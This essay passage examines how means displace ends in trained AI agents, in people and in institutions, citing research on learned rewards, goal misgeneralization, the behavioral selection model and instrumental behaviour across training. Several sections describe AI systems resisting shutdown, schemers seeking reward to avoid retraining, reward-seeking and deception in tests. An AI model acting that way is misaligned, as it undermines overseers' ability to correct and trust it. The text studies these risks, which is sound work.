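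Suppose a habit appears in one attempt in 1,000, and each round of training raises its odds by 1%. After 1,000 rounds the odds have grown by a factor of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and the habit appears in 95% of attempts. This can happen without the developer wanting the habit or even noticing it. But a habit the model never tries can't spread this way, no matter how well it would have scored.

Training can lead a model to replace an end with a means in two ways. It may reward the means directly, or the model may learn to pursue the means even though training rewards only the end.

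### Rewards that pay for means

Developers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they have a program infer a reward from people's choices. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) explain how this can go wrong in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She could make the same choice because she likes the taste of vegetables, or because she dislikes it but eats them for her health. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case, but look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

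In a common training method, people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour and pick the better one. The method assumes that people judge each clip by the sum of its rewards, but they also care about where the clip leads. The reward of being in situation *s* is *r*(*s*). The value of *s*, written *V*(*s*), is the total reward from *s* onwards if the agent acts as well as possible, with each step's reward counted relative to the long-run average. In Marklund and colleagues' model, people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards plus the value of the situation in which it ends.

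Now take two clips that start in the same situation, *s*, and last one step, so that one ends in *a* and the other in *b*. A person picks the first with probability

σ([*r*(*s*) + *V*(*a*)] − [*r*(*s*) + *V*(*b*)]) = σ(*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The shared reward cancels, so only the values affect the choice. The method, however, puts the choice down to a difference in reward between *a* and *b*. With enough comparisons to link every situation, the reward it learns equals *V* plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of *r* and *V*.

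A world with three situations shows how much harm this can do. An agent in the "common state" can try to move to the "instrumental goal", and succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. From there it can either stay or move on to the "terminal goal", which pays a large reward, *M*, and always sends it back to the common state. With ε = 1/15 and *M* = 20, the numbers are:

| | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
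|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value, compared with the common state | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 |

An agent that always moves spends, on average, 15 steps in the common state for every step at each goal. It earns 19 every 17 steps, or 1.12 per step, which is the best possible average. The instrumental goal is worth 16.8 more than the common state because being there saves an average wait of 15 steps, each worth 1.12. An agent that reaches the instrumental goal and stays there averages −1 per step, the worst possible result.

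Suppose the learned reward is (1 − β)*r* + β*V*, where β measures how much it mixes means with ends. If β is 10%, staying at the instrumental goal earns a learned reward of 0.78 per step and always moving earns 1.22, so the agent still behaves well. If β is 15%, staying earns 1.66 and moving earns 1.26, so the agent stays at the instrumental goal forever, which is the worst possible result for the person it was supposed to help. The agent switches when β reaches about 12.6%, or about 1.1% if the prize is 1,000 and ε is 1/100.

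Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, leads to the worst outcome in this world if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. An ε below β/3 and an *M* above 9/β² are sufficient. If the learned reward is simply *V* and ε is 1/15, any prize above 1.08 is large enough. That covers nearly every prize worth pursuing, since reaching the prize carries a penalty of 1.

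The world is so sensitive because the agent can't return often to the situation that gives a large reward, and it can stay as long as it likes in one that has a high value but gives little reward. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has both features. The player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, and getting the key completes the level, after which there is no more reward to get. In a 2018 experiment, an agent whose reward function was learned from people climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

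The same confusion could make an AI system resist being switched off. Instrumental convergence already gives an agent one reason to survive, and this could add another. If people want an agent to shut down but its learned reward function rewards steps towards shutdown, the agent may stay on so that it can keep taking those steps.

The theorem about slight confusion covers only this three-situation world, and a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of *r* and *V*. Rewarding progress also isn't always a mistake. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to design bonuses for progress that don't change which behaviour is best, essentially by taking a bonus back when the agent loses ground. The agent on the ladder hasn't undergone terminalization, because it never had the players' goal. Its reward was a bad proxy for that goal from the start.

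### Agents that collect useless keys

An agent can learn to pursue a means even when the reward is right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave some of the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained small networks to play simple video games. In one game, an agent explores a maze that contains keys and locked chests. The agent earns a reward for opening a chest, which uses up a key, but not for picking up a key.

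During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense for the agent to collect every key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys it already had, which were pictured in the corner of the screen.

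Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent can more easily learn to pursue keys than chests because it comes across keys more often than it earns rewards. The two goals led to much the same behaviour in training.

In another of their games, the agent had to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent learned to find coins anywhere even when the coins in training were scattered over only the last fifth of each level.

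Overvaluing keys seems harder to fix than the coin problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built a similar maze in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Ordinary training kept producing agents that put too much effort into keys until about 10% of the training levels had plenty of keys and few chests. Their theory explains why a few such levels may not be enough. If only 1% of levels separate the two goals, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1% of the maximum score, so training that stops within 1% of the best score could still produce that agent.

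Another method trained agents more often on the levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible score. In theory this prevents the problem, and in practice it usually helped. But the method requires knowing the best possible score, and in the maze with keys, one version that relied on a rough estimate did worse than ordinary training.

The agents' case is closer to the taste for sugar, since a process that rewarded opening chests produced agents with a taste for keys. They kept collecting keys that no longer served any purpose, but this does not establish that they came to love keys for their own sake. The researchers had stopped the training by then, so the agents could not learn from disappointment, as the rats with the lever did. There is also little evidence that the agents ever had opening chests as an end.

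Language models can show a weaker version of the same bias. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a complete map of a small grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

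The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

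The model could see that there was no door, so it had no good reason to pursue the key. But the effect was small, since about 97% of its moves in the grid without a door were the best available. The researchers hadn't trained it on these grids, so it can't have learned from them that keys lead to rewards. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal didn't fully suppress the association. If so, a model can become attracted to a means without ever having used it.

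### Why a score can't reveal a motive

A change of maze exposed the agent that collected keys. More capable models may be harder to catch, because a model that understands how developers train it could score well for many different reasons. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat an AI model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that affect its actions and that gain or lose influence during training. For an AI that writes code, a simplified version of their causal graph is:

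actions → tests passed and a grader's approval → reward → influence in deployment → long-run consequences

Deployment is the period when people use the AI for real work. To predict how strongly training favours a motive, one finds its object on the graph and asks whether an AI that pursued that object skilfully would also increase the motive's influence in deployment. Three kinds of motive can do this as well as possible:

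- **Fitness-seekers** want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- **Schemers** want a long-run consequence, such as a world full of paperclips, and pursue reward because they need influence to bring it about.
- **Kludges** combine narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader, that together produce top scores.

Reinforcement learning strengthens patterns according to what the model did and what reward followed, so two motives that lead to the same actions in every training task earn the same reward. Similarly, three pupils might always come top of the class for different reasons: one loves high marks, another needs them to get into medical school, and the third enjoys sums, neat handwriting and the teacher's praise. A teacher who sees only their exam papers can't tell them apart, and setting more of the same exams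 won't help.

The difference matters once testing is over. If developers honestly offer a high reward for doing something harmful, an AI that wants only reward will accept. A schemer may refuse, because accepting could lead the developers to retrain it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in August that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed driven mainly by learning how they were scored.

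The motive that developers intend may not earn the highest score. If a coding test contains a mistake, an AI that only wants to write correct code will fail it, while one that wants to pass tests may find a way to pass. But Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to produce AIs that score perfectly. Many current models finish training without ever trying some of the tricks that would have raised their scores, so the intended motive may survive even if it earns slightly less reward.

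Scores don't determine which of the three kinds of motive an AI develops, so other features of training must. Mallen and Shlegeris call these features "implicit priors", and one of them closely resembles terminalization. A schemer pursues reward only as long as reward serves its further goal, so it needs some way to check that this is still true. If reward always serves that goal during training, the check never affects what the AI does. The check could then gradually disappear, leaving an AI that wants reward for its own sake. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 follow-up from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, added that the check might never develop.

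This is a clear account of how a means could become an end inside a single AI, without a rival, but it is a conjecture. An idle part of a network decays only if something in the training weakens it or reuses it for another purpose.

Other priors may favour schemers. Far more long-run goals would lead an AI to scheme than there are versions of fitness-seeking, so one might expect training to produce a schemer more often. A commenter objected that such counting is uninformative unless one knows how readily networks learn each kind of goal. The objection is strong because networks often find the rule behind their training examples, even though a large network has far more ways to memorize the examples than to find the rule.

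Speed may favour fitness-seekers, because they don't have to work out how reward serves some distant goal. Kludges may be faster still. Another commenter replied that slowness matters only if it lowers the reward, in which case it is part of ordinary selection and not a separate prior. The reply was that a network can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before producing each piece of text, which limits slow reasoning whatever the reward.

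The order of events may matter too. An AI that gets caught at a trick early in training may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have earned more reward. The graph can't represent this because it shows only a single round of training.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the model leaves out reflection, which may be its most serious problem. An AI that can think about its own goals might change them for reasons that have little to do with reward. According to a later clarification of the model, reflection might indeed be the main source of AI motives. Much of what people want comes from culture, not natural selection, and the clarification predicts something similar for AIs once they can remember more and communicate better. The model is therefore most useful for systems whose motives still come mainly from training.

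### A rate that rose and then fell

If power and survival help with almost any goal, one might expect models to show more interest in both as training continues. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a language model whose developers have published versions saved at many points during training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

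The researchers gave 16 of the saved versions the same 76 tasks. These describe situations in which an AI might evade shutdown, hack a computer, copy itself, hide unwanted behaviour, deceive someone or merely appear to share people's aims. Another AI model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for signs of such behaviour, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.5:

| Point in training | Tasks with instrumental behaviour | Rate |
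|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 600 | 24 | 31.6% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

The final version had the lowest rate of such behaviour, so optimization didn't always push the model towards it. Compared with the version that had only learned to imitate, the final version stopped showing the behaviour on 13 tasks and started on three. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the same two stages of training, though the researchers didn't test the versions in between.

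There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning lowered the rate than that it raised it first, and it may not have raised it at all. Ten of the 16 additional tasks at the peak had already appeared before reinforcement learning began, and the versions saved just before and after step 200 had rates of only 34% and 38%. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of responses at the peak, compared with 88% for the final version.

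Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training with a program that checks math or coding answers gives a model little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. This fits the behavioral selection model, in which a means gains influence only if pursuing it helps earn reward. Training on long projects, where money or access to computers would improve the score, might have the opposite effect.

The study measured what the model wrote, and the model may have become less likely to express such reasoning without losing the tendency behind it. The researchers also capped responses at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so the judge may have missed some plans if later versions took longer to reach them. A study of one family of models on 76 tasks can't show that reinforcement learning is safe. But it counts against the idea that each round of training makes a model more inclined to seek power,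 regardless of what the training rewards.

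## Whether better coordination could prevent the displacement

Better coordination could not have helped the agents that learned to collect useless keys, because none of them had anyone to coordinate with. People in a hospital or a bank can negotiate with each other, so better agreements might keep them to their purposes. The test for a coordination failure checks whether they would by assuming that agreements are free and binding while everyone's wants and knowledge stay the same.

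### A hospital in perfect agreement

Better coordination would not be enough to prevent instrumental goals from displacing final ones. The displacement could still happen in a hospital where all the staff, from the porters to the board, want healthy patients more than pay or rank, can make binding promises to each other at no cost, and have no other hospital nearby. No real hospital has this much cooperation.

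The staff can't observe health directly, but they can count how many patients are readmitted within 30 days. Suppose they use this count to compare early and late discharge after an operation. With early discharge, 4% of patients are readmitted and 20% are still in pain a year later. With late discharge, 6% are readmitted and 10% are still in pain a year later. The staff see only the readmissions, so they vote unanimously for early discharge. For every 1,000 patients, this prevents 20 readmissions and causes 100 more cases of lasting pain, though nobody has cheated or put their own interests first.

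They could agree to telephone every patient after a year, but only if the idea occurs to them. People can agree to act on what they know or suspect, but agreeing doesn't reveal what they are missing. *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), by the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, develops a theory of teams, meaning groups of people who want the same thing but know different things. Even with the best rules, a team usually achieves less than it could if every member knew everything the others know.

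A ward manager who checks the readmission figure every morning for ten years may also come to value it for its own sake, as a miser values money. Her colleagues share her original goal, but that doesn't change how she learns. The staff might foresee the problem and agree to change the measures every two years. This could work if they started early, but once she valued the figure for its own sake, she would see nothing to fix. The agreement would also be more like a restraint on her future self than a bargain, because that future self has no say in it.

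The hospital still has to promote people by results it can see. If luck accounts for half the variation in those results, the hospital chooses no better than the foundation that picked proposals by their scores. If managers who value the figures for their own sake also get slightly better figures, they will gradually fill the senior posts, even though everybody voted for the promotion rule with the patients in mind.

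Real hospitals have quarrels too, and agreements can settle some of those. So it helps to separate three sources of displacement. People may lack information, their values may change (or people with other values may replace them), or the parts of the whole may want different things. A free agreement can remove only conflict among the parts, and it can't always do that:

| Case | Main source | Would a free agreement stop it? |
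|---|---|---|
| Rat farms in Hanoi | Conflict between officials and residents | Probably |
| Foundation choosing the proposal with the top score | Lack of information | No |
| Nurse who neglects unmeasured care to earn a bonus | Conflict and lack of information | Only if someone can see the care |
| Shop owner who loves the total in the accounts | Changed values | No |
| Charity whose growth-seeking units take over | Selection, which changes who holds the budget | Only if they want something more than growth |
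| Chromosome that spreads by disabling rival sperm | Conflict among parts | No, because chromosomes can't agree to anything |

In principle, better coordination could have prevented the displacement in Hanoi, even though the rat farmers didn't need to compete with anyone. Suppose that raising a rat cost half a cent and the city paid a cent for its tail. The farmer gained half a cent and the city got nothing for its money. If the city had instead paid farmers 0.6 cents a rat to close down, both sides would have gained. In reality such an offer would have attracted new rat farmers, but an agreement that cost nothing to police could have ruled that out.

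The people who run the charity's growth-seeking units could also sign an agreement to cap growth. If they want growth because they think it helps the mission, they might accept the cap once someone showed them that it doesn't. But those who want growth for its own sake will ask for compensation, and the obvious compensation is a bigger budget.

Agreement can resolve a conflict among parts only if the parts have preferences and can stick to what they agreed. The mouse chromosome doesn't have preferences, and as far as anyone knows, neither do the separate habits that reinforcement learning strengthens within an AI model.

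### Bargains inside one head

Some theorists would say it is too soon to give up on agreement. They think a person is made up of competing interests, and that displacement happens when those interests fail to cooperate. Ainslie, the psychiatrist who proposed the term "hijacker" for addictive proxies, has developed this idea in detail.

He starts from the way people and animals discount delayed rewards. A reward of size *A* after a delay *D* has a present value of roughly

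*A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *k* measures impatience. This curve, called hyperbolic, rises steeply as the reward gets close. Take a drink worth 60 and a clear head worth 100 that comes a day later, and let *k* be 1 per day. A day before the drink is available, it is worth 30 and the clear head 33, so the person plans to stay sober. Half a day before, each is worth 40. When the drink is on the table, it is worth 60 and the clear head only 50, and the plan collapses. A person who took off the same percentage for every day of delay would never reverse a preference like this.

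If the same choice comes up every evening, the person would always like to drink tonight and abstain on all the other nights. Someone who reasons like this each evening drinks every evening. But over four evenings, valued from the first, always drinking is worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125 and always abstaining is worth 50 + 33 + 25 + 20 = 128. So even with a glass in hand, the person would rather always abstain than always drink. The person's successive selves are in much the same position as Bill and Rose with their caps.

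A person's successive selves can avoid drinking every night by treating tonight's choice as a precedent. If drinking tonight makes it likely that I will drink tomorrow and the day after, then I am choosing between the total value of drinking on all those nights and the total value of abstaining, and I should abstain. Ainslie thinks this is what willpower consists of. Critics accept that tonight's choice is evidence about later ones but deny that any bargaining takes place. It's true that tomorrow's self has no way to reward or punish tonight's, but the reason to abstain holds whether or not we call this bargaining.

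Some displacement probably does result from a coordination failure. Perhaps the shop owner still wants to spend evenings with the children, but each evening one more hour on the accounts seems worth it. All the owner's successive selves might then prefer a rule of closing at six, which would solve the problem.

An owner who has come to love the total is not divided in this way. Ainslie gives other examples of proxies that can become goals, such as believing that it is morally good to avoid a certain food, or that Matisse painted a picture one has bought. These beliefs can be rewarding without predicting anything, much as paper money can hold its value without gold behind it. If such a goal lasts, the person may no longer have a dissenting self to bargain with.

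Agreements people make with themselves can also cause displacement. *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006) says that people can achieve only partial consistency in their choices, and that the most effective method, seeing each choice as a precedent, has compulsive side effects. A man who stays sober this way may be unable to drink a toast at his daughter's wedding, even if one glass would do him no harm. He adopted the rule to live a better life, but now he protects the rule itself, as Merton's officials do.

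The corresponding view of organizations comes from principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party (the principal) can get another (the agent) to act on its behalf. Owners want profit, managers want promotion and staff want a quiet life, so perhaps an organization loses its purpose simply because its contracts are bad.

But in the theory, bad contracts result from a combination of conflicting interests and missing information, as with the nurse's punctuality bonus. Being free to sign contracts doesn't change what the nurse wants or what the hospital can see. The theory also usually takes the principal's goal as given, so it is little help when the board itself has come to value its targets for their own sake.

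### What strangers can check

Agreements can make displacement worse, because parties who can't observe each other need terms that outsiders can check. Two neighbouring shopkeepers who promise to keep decent hours can each see whether the other is doing so. But if two hundred hospitals promise to give decent care, they will need auditors to check them against something that can be counted.

Nguyen borrows an explanation of this from the historian Theodore Porter. Numbers leave out most of the context that judgments in words depend on, so a distant office can read them and add them up. For example, the English once measured land in hides, each enough to support a family. A hide was smaller where the soil was better, and only local people could say how large one should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a central government can administer land measured in acres.

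Suppose a family needs 60 acres in the valley or 120 on the moor. A king who wants to treat two soldiers equally gives each of them 90 acres. The family in the valley then has 50% more land than it needs, and the family on the moor has 25% less than it needs. The king would have done better to grant land in hides, each enough to support one family, but he would have had to trust somebody in each place to measure them.

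The political scientist James Scott makes a similar argument about states, a term he uses for any large institution, including corporations. They can manage only what reaches them in a standard form, which he calls "legible". Nguyen emphasizes that this doesn't require bad intentions or capitalism. A charity needs legible information to act as one body, and he thinks even a fully socialist bureaucracy could capture people's values. So ending competition wouldn't end the demand for simple measures, and wider agreements would probably increase it.

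According to Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, whose history of grading Nguyen cites, early American school grades differed from school to school and existed mainly to encourage pupils. Coordinating on standard grades let pupils move easily between schools and let employers compare them. But unlike a teacher's written comments, a single average can't be tailored to whether a pupil will become a nurse or a lawyer.

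Agreements can leave room for judgment. A contract can require "reasonable care" and let a court decide what that means, and a national health service can set a broad aim and let each district work out how to pursue it. These arrangements depend on trusting the court or the district. That trust is harder to establish among strangers, who most need a formal agreement.

### Discipline from outside

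Rivalry also has some benefits that an agreement might remove. John and colleagues describe a "proxy cascade" in large organizations, in which each level sets a measure that the level below treats as its goal. A company that wants profit might judge its sales department by revenue, and the department might judge its staff by how many phone calls they make.

Suppose a salesperson can make 40 unhurried calls a day and close four sales, or make 100 rushed calls and close two. If the salesperson rushes, the department head has a reason to notice, because revenue falls. If the department hides the fall with an accounting trick, the company's managers have a reason to notice, because profit falls. If nobody notices, the company may go bankrupt. The threat of bankruptcy therefore gives people at every level a reason to repair the measures they set for the level below.

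If all the companies in an industry agreed never to let each other fail, they would remove this threat. A state that owned them all would also remove it, and the usual example is the Soviet economy. In a famous story, which John and colleagues call apocryphal, planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got millions of flimsy, useless ones. They then rewarded it for the weight of its nails, and it made a single enormous nail.

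In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could, because the plan counted their output in tons. The economist Joseph Berliner interviewed former Soviet managers for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). They described hiding how much their factories could produce, to get an easier plan, and letting quality slip to fulfil the plan they got. Soviet factories that made things nobody wanted seldom had to close.

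This was not a clean test of coordination, though. Soviet managers and planners wanted different things and deceived each other, so they were a long way from the hospital in perfect agreement. And what the factories lacked may have been customers who could refuse their goods, which isn't quite the same as lacking rivals. The Soviet armed forces kept their own inspectors in the factories that supplied them, with the power to reject bad work, and Soviet weapons were generally much better than Soviet household goods. (They also got the best materials, so the inspectors can't take all the credit.)

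The cascade can also fail in a market. Wells Fargo kept its sales goals for more than a decade while investors admired the results. Even when the cascade works, it only keeps the lower measures in line with the top one, profit, which is not the same as the good of society. Suppose a factory saves £100 by dumping waste that does £150 of damage downstream. Dumping raises profit, so market pressure favours it at every level of the firm.

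A tax of £150 would make the dumping unprofitable. John and colleagues mention such taxes as a standard way to realign the market's measures with society's goals. But an authority that can overrule the factory has to impose the tax, and if the factory can move abroad, several countries may have to impose it together. Correcting the market's own measure therefore usually takes coordination, even though rivalry can help correct the measures inside a firm.

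### Hanson's cultural drift

Hanson, who described the race to burn the cosmic commons, also worries about the opposite danger of too little competition. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares humanity to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer well enough for its speed. He argues that cultures stay adaptive only if they vary enough and face enough selection to keep up with their own drift and with changes in their surroundings.

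Three hundred years ago, he says, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine or disease frequently tested them. When one went wrong, its neighbours soon replaced it. Today a single elite culture dominates the world, cultures rarely die, and the world economy doubles in less than 20 years. Technologies and business practices still improve, because one firm can change them by itself. But norms that people can't easily change on their own, such as how many children to have, could drift a long way before anything corrected them.

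Hanson expects falling birth rates to shrink the world's population and economy, and small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, to dominate within a few centuries. The roughly 400,000 Amish would grow to about 13 billion in 300 years if they doubled every 20 years, but to only about 72 million if they doubled every 40. The forecast therefore depends heavily on their growth rate staying the same for centuries.

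*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view this would be a problem. If the Amish replace a culture that has too few children, selection is working as it should. The losses Hanson fears, such as liberal values and new technology, are losses by the standards of the dying culture, so one could simply say that its birth rate is too low. Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that would disappear with it, and that he takes an outside view to show them the threat. He added that the fall of a culture this widespread would probably do damage everywhere. Others in the discussion doubted the forecast, because some Amish may rediscover liberal values and split off as their population grows, and birth rates elsewhere may recover.

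The word "adaptive" is a bigger difficulty for the question of displaced ends. An adaptive culture is one that persists, which does not mean that it serves what its members care about. The rats that gave up art were well adapted to their island. Hanson answers that a culture has to survive to achieve anything else. This is true, but a culture could also survive by giving up everything its members wanted it for.

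A commenter suggested a version of the argument that avoids this difficulty. Without selection, harmful mutations build up in a species and it loses abilities. A culture that faces no selection may likewise get worse at achieving whatever it values, which would be a real drawback of a world that had agreed to stop competing. But the evidence for this is weak, because the trends Hanson points to, such as rising mental illness and excessive spending on education, have many other possible explanations.

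The remedies are also unattractive. Hanson considers splitting the world into many small, isolated cultures, which would slow innovation. He also considers a return of poverty, war and disease, which he admits would do severe harm. He isn't confident that any of these would be enough.

### Time to correct mistakes

Despite these dangers, relief from rivalry gives institutions time to test their targets. A hospital that doesn't fear closure can suspend a target for a year and see what happens to its patients. This is hard to do when the hospital might lose its contracts to a neighbour with shorter queues, even if its staff suspect that the target is doing harm.

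Some philosophers propose something similar for all of humanity, a "long reflection" in which we would first make ourselves safe and then spend a very long time working out what we value before doing anything irreversible. Hanson objects that preventing major changes for so long would itself change society enormously, including people's attitudes to change. *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* replies that most of human history was extremely static compared with the period since the Industrial Revolution, and that many people are already keen to slow change down. This makes a long pause seem more natural, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point that people at the end of the pause might no longer want what people at the start wanted.

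Having more time also helps people only if they use it to check their measures. The naturalization bureau that ruled against Bernt Balchen had no rivals, but nothing suggests that it used this freedom to reconsider its rules.

A system that escapes outside discipline won't necessarily collapse or even do great harm. Fernández-Dols, a social psychologist who thinks the goal is often the problem, points out that churches have lasted for many centuries even though observing their rites doesn't reliably make people saints. He suggests that a loose connection between measures and goals can help a system last, because it lets people live with official goals that would be too demanding, or even inhuman, to pursue exactly. For example, a village that falsely reports meeting an excessive grain quota may be much better off than one that hands over the grain. This is a good reason not to tighten every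 loose measure, but it doesn't help people who want the goal achieved.

### One authority over everything

The limiting case of coordination is a singleton, which has no rivals. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says it must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control such things as taxes and territory. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, a powerful AI, or even a moral code that told its followers to favour one another, if the code spread to everyone. All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems.

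With that ability, a singleton could end arms races and stop colonists from burning up the stars. It wouldn't matter whether people with good values could copy their rivals' strategies, because no rival could overtake the singleton. It could also counter value erosion by changing the traits that lead to success, which Bostrom calls reshaping the fitness function.

But the singleton can reshape the fitness function only if it recognizes the traits it wants to discourage. In the earlier charity example, growth-seeking units start with half the budget and grow by 10% a round while the others stay level. Suppose head office imposes a levy that exactly cancels their growth and returns the money to donors, but fails to recognize one growth-seeking unit in five. These hidden units start with 10% of the budget. After 40 rounds they have grown by a factor of 45 and hold 83% of the budget, compared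 with the 98% that growth-seekers would hold without any levy. Head office had enough power to prevent this but not enough information, and its levy also favored growth-seekers that looked like the other units.

Selection among people would continue too. Bostrom (2009) cites the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control and regards large families as a blessing. Their women had nine children on average, so the group kept growing even though many members left. He expects that if modern conditions lasted long enough, humans would evolve an aversion to contraceptives and a strong desire for big families. A singleton that abolished war would not prevent this unless it also controlled who had children, a power most people would find frightening in any government.

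A singleton would also lose the protection that states now get from each other. Bostrom notes that when a state adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it or invade it, some of its people may emigrate, and better ideas may reach it from abroad. The success of its neighbours can inspire reformers. None of this could happen to a bad singleton, because there would be no other groups, and the between-group term of the Price equation would be zero. Bostrom thinks surveillance could make a singleton permanently stable, in which case its mistakes could also become permanent.

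He suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies within its borders to reduce this danger. This seems sensible, since it would let people compare different ways of living without going to war over them. But somebody would have to decide which societies were doing well. If a ministry did so, it would need measures, and the societies would learn to score well on them. If people could move freely between societies, their choices would be harder to fake than scores, but a society could still attract people by offering them something they would later regret.

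Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need strong limits on some kinds of competition, but he doubts that anyone could stop all the selection that matters. Selection happens at many levels at once, and he isn't sure what stopping it at every level would even mean. He also worries that terminalization could give agents an advantage even inside a unified system. Preventing this would take extraordinary foresight and control, and he finds that much control frightening in itself.

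His doubt seems right, partly because selection is also one way people learn. Doctors drop treatments that fail, and scientists abandon theories that make bad predictions. A singleton that ended all selection would lose these ways of correcting itself, so it would have to stop only the kinds that pull it away from its purpose. To identify those, its officials would need to see how well it was achieving that purpose, and they would be no better able to do this than the staff who voted for early discharge.

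## What can keep an end in place

A remedy has to match the process that displaces the final goal. The staff who voted unanimously for early discharge needed someone to phone a few hundred patients a year later, not more trust in each other. Those calls would not have helped the shop owner who loved the total in the accounts, or the charity whose growth-seeking units took over.

### Paying less for a distorted measure

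When a measure is a poor guide to the goal, an employer can attach less money to it. The economist George Baker worked out how much less in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002). Each task a worker might do adds something to the employer's goal and something to the measure. Picture these contributions as two arrows of lengths *F* (goal) and *G* (measure), with an angle θ between them, as in Braganza's model. The worker earns a bonus of *b* per unit of the measure, cares only about pay, and bears a cost of *a*²/2 for effort *a* on any task. The worker then follows the measure's arrow with a total effort of *bG*, and the net benefit to both sides is

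*bFG* cos θ − *b*²*G*²/2.

This is largest when *b* = (*F*/*G*) cos θ.

Suppose the units of the measure make the two arrows equally long. A bonus of 1 then makes the worker try exactly as hard as the employer would ideally want, but in the direction of the measure. The percentages below compare the net benefit with what the employer could achieve by rewarding the goal itself:

| Angle | Best bonus | Net benefit with the best bonus | Net benefit with a bonus of 1 |
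|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 75% | 73% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 50% | 41% |
| 60° | 0.5 | 25% | 0% |
| 75° | 0.26 | 7% | −48% |

At 60°, doubling the bonus from 0.5 to 1 doubles the useful work but quadruples the burden of the worker's effort, leaving no net gain. If luck also affects the measure and the worker dislikes risk, the best bonus is even smaller.

The angle between a measure and the goal depends on what workers can do, which past figures may not reveal. A mild winter shortens hospital queues and saves lives, so queue lengths and deaths could rise and fall together for years even if the staff's own efforts to shorten queues save no one. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a measure is safe to reward.

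The worker in Baker's model does nothing without a bonus. Nurses and teachers already care about the goal, so the model probably overstates their need for bonuses. Wells Fargo's accounts improved after it slowed the growth of its sales goals, which is consistent with Baker's advice, but the bank also began to police sales more closely, and that may explain some of the improvement.

### More measures, audits and judgment

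A hospital that rewards punctuality can also reward feeding and washing patients. Together the two measures may track the goal even if neither does alone. But the new measure has to cover something the old one leaves out. Adding queue length to waiting times, for example, would barely change the nurse's incentives. The experiments on surrogation offer some support for using several measures. An employer can also keep secret which measure will count this year. Workers who dislike risk will then attend to both tasks, but will want higher pay for the uncertainty.

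Audits work best against cheating. Suppose a teacher can gain $1,000 by changing pupils' answers, and officials retest 5% of classrooms under supervision. Cheating then loses money on average if getting caught costs the teacher more than $20,000. But retests like those in Chicago detect only fraud, not narrow teaching.

An audit needs only a sample, so it can measure something closer to the goal. If the hospital called 400 patients from each group after a year, it would expect about 80 of those discharged early and 40 of those discharged late to be in pain, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The hospital would be wise not to tie anyone's pay to the results. The share of accounts with real deposits stayed informative at Wells Fargo partly because nobody earned a bonus for raising it.

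A ward sister can judge qualities that are hard to measure, such as whether a nurse is kind, and her opinion is harder to game than a score. It is also harder to check, as Haig pointed out, so staff have to trust her to be fair. Her judgment protects the end only while she still cares about it. The manager who came to love the readmission figure, for example, would judge nurses by that figure.

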